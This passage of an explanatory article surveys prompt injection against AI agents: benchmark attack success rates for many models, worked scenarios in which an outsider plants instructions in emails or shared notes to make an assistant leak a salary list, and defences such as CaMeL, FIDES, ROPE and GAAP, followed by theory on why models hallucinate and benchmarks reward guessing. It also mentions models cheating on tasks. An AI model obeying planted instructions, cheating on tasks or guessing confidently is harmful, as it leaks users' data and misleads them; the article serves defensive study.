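| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Older or weaker models benefited most from the filters. Attackers broke Opus 4.8 in 81 of the 129 browser scenarios without safeguards, but in only one with auto mode on. For Mythos 5, another Claude model, the number fell from 71 to none. Probes alone helped less. They made no measurable difference to Opus 5 in computer use when extended thinking was off, and in the coding test attackers broke Mythos 5 in 11 scenarios with probes and 8 without.

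No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, a result The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Some risk could remain, however. If attacks could break 2.3% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would contain no failures about 5% of the time. Anthropic also does not state whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks against auto mode itself. An attacker who knows about both layers and can practise against them might do better.

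However, the attackers, like those in the experiment by Nasr and colleagues, had advantages that Marek would usually lack, including many attempts with no risk of getting caught. In the browser test, Anthropic also chose scenarios in which the agent was certain to see the injection. The coding test was easier for the model in one way, because Shade learned its attacks on earlier models before Anthropic used it against Opus 5.

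### What repeated attempts show

If every attempt had the same probability p of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

P(success within k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 5, with p = 0.2% and k = 15, this gives 3.0%, while the reported rate is 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the gap, since even p = 0.15% would give 2.2%. The gap is larger for weaker models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Opus 4.5's rates on Agent Red Teaming, an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

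| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. If 96 of 100 scenarios were immune and each attempt on the other four had a 5% chance of success, the average success rate per attempt would be 0.2%, as for Opus 5. With 15 attempts at each scenario, an attacker would have a 54% chance of breaking each vulnerable one and no chance of breaking the rest, which averages to 2.1% over all 100.

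The computer-use test shows the same effect in an extreme form. Attackers made 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 and about 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. If every attempt had independently had the average chance of success, attackers would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios.

So the formula overstates the danger to a randomly chosen user. But if Anna's assistant works in one of the vulnerable situations, her risk per malicious email is much higher than 0.2%, and attackers can look for such situations. The formula also doesn't account for attackers who revise an attack after each failure, and who may succeed more often on later attempts than on the first.

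### The yardsticks change

Reported attack success rates have fallen quickly, but part of the fall comes from changes in measurement. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 gave Opus 4.5 a rate of 16.5% within 100 attempts, where The Decoder had reported 63% for the same model. Gray Swan and Anthropic had corrected grading errors, and Anthropic no longer counted direct injections. Opus 4.6 scored 14.8% on the revised test, or 21.7% with extended thinking, so it improved little, if at all, on Opus 4.5.

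A test can also become uninformative once a model resists every attack in it. Shade never broke Opus 4.6 in the coding test, even with 200 attempts per scenario. In the July report, attackers broke the later Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. A stronger attacker is a more likely explanation than a less resistant model, though Anthropic does not directly compare the two versions of the test. In computer use, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Against Opus 5, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. This suggests real progress, though the attacker may have changed here too.

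Comparisons between models are most reliable when the models take the same test at the same time. On all three adaptive tests in the July report, attackers succeeded far less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8.

### Results from outside the developers

Anthropic designed the browser test and ran it on its own model, which is a reason for caution. Other developers have disclosed less, according to VentureBeat's comparison of vendors' documents for models from the first half of 2026. Anthropic published injection tests for four kinds of agent use. OpenAI published a test for one, with a single score on known attacks, and Google published none for its Gemini 3 models.

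Comparisons between vendors have another flaw. On the benchmark of 1,130 attacks, Anthropic tested Claude without extra safeguards but tested rival models through their public services, which may have filters. Any such filters would make the rival models look more resistant than they are, so this difference would not explain Claude's lead.

Gray Swan also runs its own tests and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers models up to November 2026. It keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, even by accident. iAfrica reports that attackers broke Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the best result, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, the worst. Gray Swan says that it pays for these public evaluations itself. It also works with developers it assesses, including Nvidia, whose model scored poorly even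 though the two companies created 12 of the tracker's tests together.

iAfrica gives no injection rates for three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, though it notes that Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. Its figures of 4.1% for the two Claude models and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra measure cheating on tasks, not prompt injection.

*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, finds higher rates for some models. PromptArmor took long professional tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks modelled on ones it had discovered in real products. The table shows its results beside Gray Swan's. The Gray Swan figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's system card, and the other three come from press reports on the tracker, including Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The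 attacks behind these figures may therefore not be identical.

| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | FrontierBreach |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 50.0% |

PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and benefits if the danger looks large. Its margins of error are also wide, at 4.2 percentage points either way for Opus 5, and it ran every model at medium reasoning effort. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 2% and 10%. More likely, a model's resistance depends on the task and the style of attack, so a company can't assume the rate from one benchmark will hold in its own office.

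Both sources rank the models in broadly the same order, with Google's latest models among the most resistant, GPT-5.6 Sol well behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro showing an attack success rate of 50% or more. Such large differences between models tested in the same way are good evidence that a developer's choices affect the rate. They also mean that a service's safety depends heavily on which model it uses. Attackers are improving too. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned at the tracker's launch that they now write long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

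### A million hostile documents

If 0.2% of attempts succeed, a million hostile documents would lead to about 2,000 successful injections. Attackers can reach such numbers with little effort, because one injection on a public web page can affect every agent that reads it. A rate that looks negligible to a single user may therefore be a serious problem for a service with millions of users. After tests of an earlier browser agent, Anthropic described even a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS.

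The figure of 2,000 is only a rough guide. The benchmark uses attacks selected for their strength and leaves out the filters that products add, so a typical malicious email would probably succeed less often. Attacks designed for a particular model and its filters could succeed more often.

The total could also vary widely. If a million attempts were independent, between 1,900 and 2,100 would almost always succeed. But an attacker might send the same email to a million people whose assistants work in much the same way. If all those assistants were in one of the four vulnerable situations among the 100 imagined scenarios, the email would succeed 50,000 times. If they were in any of the other situations, it would never succeed. Reports from the first victims might let the developer block the email before most of the assistants had read it.

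Finally, the calculation assumes that every agent has the access the attack needs. An assistant that can't send mail outside the company could not email the salary list to a stranger, even if it tried to follow Marek's instruction.

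## The case for limiting what a misled model can do

Some security researchers design agents on the assumption that an attacker will eventually mislead the model, so they use ordinary code to control what the model may do. Willison quotes the principle from a paper on design patterns for agents: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action, such as a payment or an email.

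A valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out. This is the confused deputy problem again, so the code that decides whether to allow an action has to check more than whose account it is. For example, it has to check what Anna asked for or where the recipient's address came from.

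### Which abilities an agent may combine

The simplest designs restrict what an agent can access. Willison's rule is that no agent should have all three of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent without private data has nothing for an attacker to steal, one that reads only trusted text never encounters the attacker's instructions, and one that cannot communicate externally cannot send the attacker what it finds.

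Outward channels are hard to close, since even an image or a link can carry data out. A single tool may combine all three abilities. Willison's example is an official connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could read public bug reports, which anyone can write. It could also open private code and publish a proposed change that revealed that code. Vendors have usually repaired such flaws by closing the outward channel. But people who connect tools from several suppliers can recreate the combination, and no single vendor can prevent it.

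Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to other harmful actions. Until someone can reliably detect injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or another reliable check. In Meta's example, an email assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without any private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change its abilities during a session, for example by searching the web first and giving up outside communication before it opens private files.

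To answer Marek, Anna's assistant needs his message, the contract and the ability to send mail, so under Meta's rule she would have to approve the reply. These rules are easy to apply but coarse, because they restrict the whole agent when one of its inputs is untrusted, even if that input has no influence on the action.

### A planner that never reads the mail

In 2023 Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed CaMeL, which adds a record of where each value came from and a program that connects the two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the parts work together.

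Suppose Anna writes, "Send our price list to Petra. Her address is in the notes from Tuesday's meeting." Several people outside the company, including Marek, can edit the notes.

1. The planning model sees only Anna's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```python
notes = read_file("tuesday-notes")
address = ask_reader("What is Petra's email address?", notes)
price_list = read_file("price-list")
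send_email(to=address, attachment=price_list)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the notes and tags them with their source.
3. The interpreter passes the notes to the reading model, which returns an address. The interpreter stores the address with its own tag, and the planning model never sees it.
4. The interpreter fetches the price list and tags it too.
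5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that examines the tags. For example, a policy might accept a recipient only from Anna's request or her contacts. This address came from the notes, so the interpreter blocks the email, or a service built this way could ask Anna about it.

Now suppose Marek has added a line to the notes that tells any assistant to send him the salary list. The reading model may try to follow that instruction, but it has no tools. The program has no line that opens the salary list, and Marek's instruction can't make the planning model add one because that model never reads the notes.

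Marek can still affect the value of `address`, for instance by writing his own address next to Petra's name. With two models and no policy, the price list would go to him. CaMeL's policy can stop this, but Petra's real address has the same tag as Marek's false one, so a policy strict enough to stop the theft also blocks the email Anna wanted.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used for most of their injection tests, measures both sides of this trade-off. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the workplace chat service Slack, with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in total. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal from the same environment. Software checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

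*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on three of the four environments. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, the agent completed 63.2% of tasks when nobody attacked it, and attackers reached their goal in 50.4% of test cases. CaMeL cut the attackers' success rate to 0.3%, but it also cut task completion by more than half, to 28.1%. Of the ten defences in the study, CaMeL reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Xinhang Ma, the first author, also leads work on a rival design, but other researchers found a similar drop. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that in the banking environment, CaMeL's policy checks stopped every attack and halved the number of tasks completed.

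CaMeL does worse on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent often has to change its plan as it learns more. It completed none of them with any of four models, according to Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*. No attack succeeded either, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent completes no tasks. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, think CaMeL does badly on AgentDyn because it has to write its whole plan before it sees any results. A newer model may not help, since they found that CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the older GPT-5.

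AgentDojo also has faults. In one test, which *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reproduces, the planted text replaces the contents of a bill that the agent is supposed to pay, so no agent could finish the task under attack. Another test counts an attack as successful if the agent tries to invite an outsider, even when the defence blocks the invitation. These faults can shift the results by a few points, which is too little to explain the losses above, which researchers measured without any attack.

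### Labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older security technique that labels data and carries the labels over to everything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses one label to record whether the data is trusted and another to list who may read it.

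When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces were, and only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, Anna, her director and Marek may read the contract, but only Anna and her director may read the salary list. A text based on both documents may therefore go to Anna and her director but not to Marek.

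Code checks the labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the call. Another allows a message only if every recipient may read everything in it. The first would stop the theft of the salary list because the request came from Marek's email, and the second would stop it because the stranger is not one of the list's permitted readers.

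Once the model has read Marek's email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, and the policy on consequential actions blocks almost any useful step. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, or have a separate model without tools answer a question about the text.

The planning model can then read the answer, if the policy allows it. To limit the risk, FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list of options. Suppose Anna asks the assistant to create a calendar event if any of her three latest emails proposes a meeting. The planning model needs only a yes or no, which is one bit. A choice among eight options would be three bits. Marek could cause a wrong answer, but he can't fit a new instruction into one bit. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES can choose its next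 step after it has the answer.

Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded when policy checks were added. The checks don't depend on how an attacker words the injection, so this result should hold up better than the near-zero attack success rates of the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

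| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Hiding untrusted text lets the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise prevent, but it still completes about three-fifths as many as it would without any protection. A better model narrows the gap. With o1, a model that reasons before answering, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%. Other failures are intended, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

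Labels can also miss information that leaks through the agent's choices. Garby and colleagues found this gap in CaMeL. Suppose a program sets a public flag to "high" and changes it to "low" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so the flag keeps its public label even though its value reveals something about the balance. CaMeL also reruns failed programs in a loop that its labels don't cover. Whether a policy blocked the program can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough reruns could reveal all of it.

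Marek would probably struggle to use these gaps, since he can't write the planning model's program. FIDES leaves similar leaks open by design, because closing them would block almost every outward call once the agent had read a secret. Garby and colleagues instead built a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof that the labels spread correctly. An agent written in it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in the banking environment, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks turned off.

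### Checking where a value came from

CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted text away from the model that plans. ROPE, the rival design led by Ma, lets the agent read everything and change its plan freely. It checks only the fields where a wrong value could do harm, such as the recipient of an email or payment. This is called origin-policy enforcement, and it works in four steps:

1. A developer lists the sensitive fields for a set of tools and gives each one a default rule about where its value may come from. For the tests, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the list and the researchers reviewed it.
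2. For each task, a model called the router reads the user's request and trusted account details, but no outside text. It adjusts the rules to the request.
3. As the agent works, software records whether each text comes from the user, from a verified source the user named, from the user's own protected records, or from somewhere else.
4. Before a sensitive tool call, software checks that the value appears in full in a text the rule accepts.

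If Anna asks the assistant to send the price list to the address Petra gave in her email, the router lists Petra as a source. The mail system has verified that Petra sent the email, so the address in it passes the check. Marek can write an email that claims to be from Petra, but he has to send it from his own account, so an address that appears only in his email will fail the check however he words it.

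Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn with four models. CaMeL had completed none of these tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, ROPE | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 36.7% | 49.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 45.0% | 37.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 21.7% | 50.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 65.0% | 45.0% | 61.8% | 0.2% |

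ROPE kept between 59% and 84% of the completed tasks, a much better tradeoff than CaMeL's. Its attack success rate was higher on AgentDojo, at around 4%, but adaptive attacks raised it by no more than 0.4 percentage points. All these results come from the team that built ROPE, and they depend on a capable router. When Gemini 3 Flash replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, it loosened too many rules, and attack success on AgentDyn rose to 5.8%. Ignoring every loosened rule reduced successful attacks to zero with all the cheaper routers the team tried, but the agent then completed at most 18.3% of tasks.

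### Protecting private data from the agent itself

FIDES and ROPE both trust the user's request, and FIDES also assumes the planning model is honest. GAAP, built by Stanley and colleagues, makes neither assumption. It guarantees that each piece of private data goes only to recipients the user has approved for it, even if an attacker controls the model's output.

GAAP keeps private data in a store, and the model can refer to the data only by name. If Anna wants to check in for a flight, the model writes a plan that uses "passport number", and an interpreter fills in the number. Before a tool call sends the number to the airline, the interpreter looks for a saved permission and prompts Anna if it finds none. GAAP also logs everything it discloses. When the airline returns a boarding confirmation, GAAP labels it as something that may contain the passport number, so Anna gets a new permission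 request before the confirmation goes to a friend. The model can request to see results and write a new plan, and the labels carry over.

GAAP leaked nothing in tests with 20 tasks and seven kinds of attack, while an ordinary agent leaked data on some tasks under each kind. GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as the ordinary agent and 10% fewer on AgentDyn, although these runs assumed that the user approved every request. Running both benchmarks cost $80.78 with GAAP and $28.25 with the ordinary agent, and an average task took 188 seconds instead of 28.

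The guarantee is strong, but it covers only secrecy. It doesn't prevent unauthorised changes, so an injection could still make the agent delete Anna's files. It also doesn't cover private data that she types into the request herself.

### What still gets through

A value can be wrong even when the field that contains it passes every check. In one of GAAP's tests, the plan used a reading model to find the most recent email about resetting a password for a company called TechServices. The model chose an email from an unsafe address, and the rest of the plan relied on that address without checking it.

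ROPE has a related weakness, because naming a source means trusting everything that source writes. If Anna asks the assistant to reply to Marek, a rule that accepts any address in Marek's messages will also accept the stranger's address in the hidden line. The router can avoid this by fixing the recipient as Marek's address. But ROPE, as tested, checks who receives an email and not what it contains, so the assistant could still send Marek the salary list. FIDES would block that email because Marek isn't listed as a reader of the salary list.

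Ma and colleagues examined all 51 fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE on the two benchmarks. In 21 cases the harm was in a message to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link that the agent sent to a colleague the user had named. In 23 cases the agent recommended a hotel that the attacker had promoted. The agent made no harmful tool call in those cases, so software that checks tool calls had nothing to block. Similarly, an email could make FIDES produce an empty summary. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could prevent FIDES from sending such a summary but would also stop it from sending accurate summaries of untrusted mail.

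The remaining seven attacks succeeded because the user had left a sensitive value entirely to outside text. Such reliance on outside text also accounts for much of the lost usefulness. In one task, the user asked the agent to collect an electricity bill from a website and pay it. ROPE refused the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered. It would have refused a fraudulent number for the same reason. Of the 96 harmless tasks that failed after ROPE had blocked something, 83 failed because the genuine value came only from text an attacker could have written.

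The AutoDojo study by Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they leave open. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies everything. "Pay the bill in this file" leaves the amount and the payee to the file. "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" leaves even the choice of action to outside text. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases for this last kind of request, compared with at most 63.9% for the other kinds. Systems that restrict tools can keep the rate low, but often by giving the agent only read-only tools, so it can't finish the job. People give an assistant open requests because they don't want to work out the steps themselves.

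Finally, someone has to write the policies and keep them correct. FIDES needs a record of who may read each document, ROPE needs a complete list of sensitive fields, and GAAP needs a description of what each tool discloses and to whom. If a developer forgets a field, ROPE's guarantee does not cover it. This work is easier for a bank with a few well-understood tools than for a person who connects a new tool every week.

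### Asking the user

When code can't decide, many of these designs ask the user. This works best when the question is specific. Descriptions of its tools let GAAP ask whether to send one named file to one named address, where it would otherwise have to ask whether to share all of the user's files with everyone reachable by email. Anna would probably notice a request to send the salary list to someone she has never heard of.

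But a user may stop reading approval requests if nearly all of them are legitimate. Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue, and Meta lists a user who blindly confirms a warning as one way its rule can fail. Meta also concedes that approval works poorly for background tasks, since the user may not be there to answer.

Stanley and colleagues found that, over 100 tasks, GAAP averaged 3.8 requests to the user per task without saving the user's answers and 1.5 when it saved them. One early task needed 57 requests, or seven with saved answers. At 1.5 per task, a user with 20 tasks a day would face about 30 requests. The researchers automated as many of the answers as they could, so the experiment measured the burden on the user but not how often a tired user would approve something harmful. Conseca, a system in which a model writes the policy for each task, made only 0.2 requests per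 task, but it leaked data under five of the seven kinds of attack.

Saved answers reduce the burden because users don't review the same disclosure twice, but skipping that review is also a risk. If Anna lets the assistant send the contract file to Marek once, it can later send him a revised version without asking her.

Approval also depends on what the user knows. A request can show Anna that a payment is going to a new account number, but she would have to phone Marek to find out whether the number is his. She might also approve a reply to Marek because he is the right recipient, and overlook that it promises payment within 60 days when the contract requires it within 30.

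## Whether hallucination can be trained away

A model can make Marek a false promise without being attacked, and checks on where an email is going would not stop it. Researchers disagree about how close training can come to eliminating such mistakes. Some have proved that false output is unavoidable under certain conditions. Others argue that much of it is guessing, which models learn because the usual tests reward it. Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala helped write leading papers on both sides, and the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

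### Facts that appear only once

A language model first learns from large text collections, in pretraining, and later learns to follow instructions, in post-training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that pretraining can produce hallucinations even if every sentence in the collection is true.

Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic from examples and apply them to new sums, but it can't work out what the stranger ate from any general rule. The result also applies only to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability occur about that often in real text.

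Suppose that 20% of the lunch reports in the training text describe a lunch that appears nowhere else in it. A method that goes back to Alan Turing suggests that about 20% of future reports will then describe lunches that aren't in the text at all. A model that only repeated lunches from the text would give them 100% of its probability, although they make up only about 80% of real reports, so it would not be calibrated. A calibrated model has to give the other 20% to lunches that aren't in the text. Nothing in the text separates the real ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false lunches.

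The theorem therefore sets a minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models, close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. In symbols, with probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ MF − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here g(H) is the share of the model's statements that are false. MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents, n. Mis measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The last two terms are small when false statements vastly outnumber true ones, which means a large s, and when the training set is large. The proof assumes that:

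- the documents are independent samples, each with at most one such fact and no falsehoods
- there are at least e^s false statements for every true one
- all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true
- the model writes freely, without a question to answer.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact in this framework is any statement that the source of the documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The bound also does not predict exact rates well. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the numerical relationship between its terms varied widely with the model and the data.

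Kalai and Vempala do not claim that the theorem explains every hallucination. Most published articles appear many times in the training text, in citations and indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Invented references must have other causes, such as a model too small to store all of its training text.

### When 20% of birthday examples appear once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". For example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

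The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose the text contains ten birthday statements, eight about Einstein and one about each of two local shopkeepers. The share is 20% because two of the ten statements are about someone who appears only once, even though two of the three people appear only once.

In symbols, the theorem is

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

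where sr is the share of examples that appear once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and N is the number of training examples. It holds with at least 99% probability. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, that these answers are random and unrelated to one another, and that the training text contains no errors. The model must also face the same mix of questions as in training.

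For birthdays, E is 364. With 100 million training examples, of which 20 million appear once, the formula gives

0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18

so a perfectly calibrated model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. A second half of the theorem shows that a calibrated model need not do much worse, since some training method keeps the error below 20.1%. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%.

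Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models because a model that gave too much or too little probability to a group of statements could improve its predictions by rescaling those probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.

A more general theorem in the same paper compares writing with judging. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, in which the model counts as accepting any statement it gives more than a certain probability. Leaving out small terms and miscalibration,

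error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

Some mistakes have nothing to do with rare facts. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted one D. A better model can avoid errors of this kind, but it cannot use reasoning to work out a birthday that the training text never mentioned.

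### Questions that defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a broader conclusion with a different argument in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program could calculate its answer to any question. A second computable function, f, gives the only correct answer to each question. A model hallucinates if, however long it trains on examples of f, it still gets some question wrong.

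Their theorem states that every computable model has some f on which it fails infinitely often. In symbols, for every model h there is a computable f such that, at every stage of training j,

h_j(q) ≠ f(q) for infinitely many questions q

The proof constructs f specifically to defeat the model:

1. List the model's stages of training as h0, h1, h2 and so on, and all possible questions as q0, q1, q2 and so on.
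2. Let the correct answer to q0 be anything except what h0 answers.
3. Let the correct answer to q1 be anything except what h0 and h1 answer, and continue in this way through the list.
4. The model at stage h0 is then wrong about every question, at stage h1 about every question from q1 onwards, and so on.

This result requires no assumption about the model's design or training data, but it doesn't show that anyone would ask the questions the model gets wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which every model gets infinitely many questions wrong when judged against the same set of correct answers. As the title implies, these failures can still be rare in practice. For example, Anna will ask none of the infinitely many questions longer than a million words.

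Xu and colleagues also name natural problems that are too hard for current models, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50, there are more than a quadrillion such strings. But they accept that their theorem doesn't explain mistakes on problems within a model's abilities, and reading the payment term in a contract is surely one of those problems.

An article in the software magazine ACM Queue gives a more practical reason for pessimism. Applications usually pick each token partly at random, so a model might get a fact right 99% of the time and wrong the other 1%. The article concludes that developers can reduce hallucination but not eliminate it.

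### Why a model that abstains escapes

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for models straight from pretraining. They give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know", so it never hallucinates. Their lower bound on the error rate still holds for this program, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, and the program is so badly calibrated that the result is zero or less. Post-training can therefore reduce hallucination by giving up calibration in this sense.

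The theorem of Xu and colleagues doesn't rule out abstention either. They note that a model can decline any number of questions, and that one that never answers never hallucinates. If a model answers a question it has not seen in training, the answer is wrong for some f, but not necessarily for the f that describes the real world. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, states that models can abstain, so hallucinations are not inevitable. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

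A system can thus avoid every false answer by answering nothing, so what matters is how many questions it can answer without making a mistake. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, proves a limit on this for yes-or-no questions. Let A be the statements that a mathematical theory can prove and B the statements it can disprove. For any consistent theory with clearly stated axioms and enough arithmetic, no computable F satisfies

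F(x) = Yes for every x in A, and F(x) = No for every x in B

A program that never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory can settle. This limit does not apply to simpler subjects, such as arithmetic with addition alone, where a program can in principle settle every question. Imamura stresses that the theorem concerns the worst case and does not predict how often a deployed model will hallucinate.

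### How tests reward guessing

Developers could use post-training to teach models to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers often teach models to guess instead, because they judge them by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is always better, however small p is.

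Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination. On most tests, a model that never guesses will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help much while the main tests reward guessing.

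They propose to change the main tests instead. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. "I don't know" would still score 0. The expected score for guessing is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The table shows what this means for a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

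| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

At t = 0.75, the model has a 60% chance of gaining one point and a 40% chance of losing three, so the average is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

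Stating the threshold in the question matters because developers could argue endlessly about how cautious a model should be under a hidden penalty, whereas a model given the threshold can adapt to it. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration, and suggest testing it by comparing a model's accuracy and errors at several thresholds. *Nature* published a later version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026.

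The scoring argument shows that benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much hallucination results. User preferences also create an incentive to guess. Imamura cites experiments in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. A company that wants to please such users has a reason to keep its model guessing, whatever the benchmarks reward.

### Whether a model can recognise its own ignorance

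Better scoring would help only if a model could detect which facts it lacks. *Incentives or Ontology* (2025) argues that it can't, because a rare fact and a missing fact both produce weak signals inside the model, and nothing there distinguishes them. If so, the model would produce "I don't know" as it does any other phrase, in contexts that resemble those where it learned the phrase.

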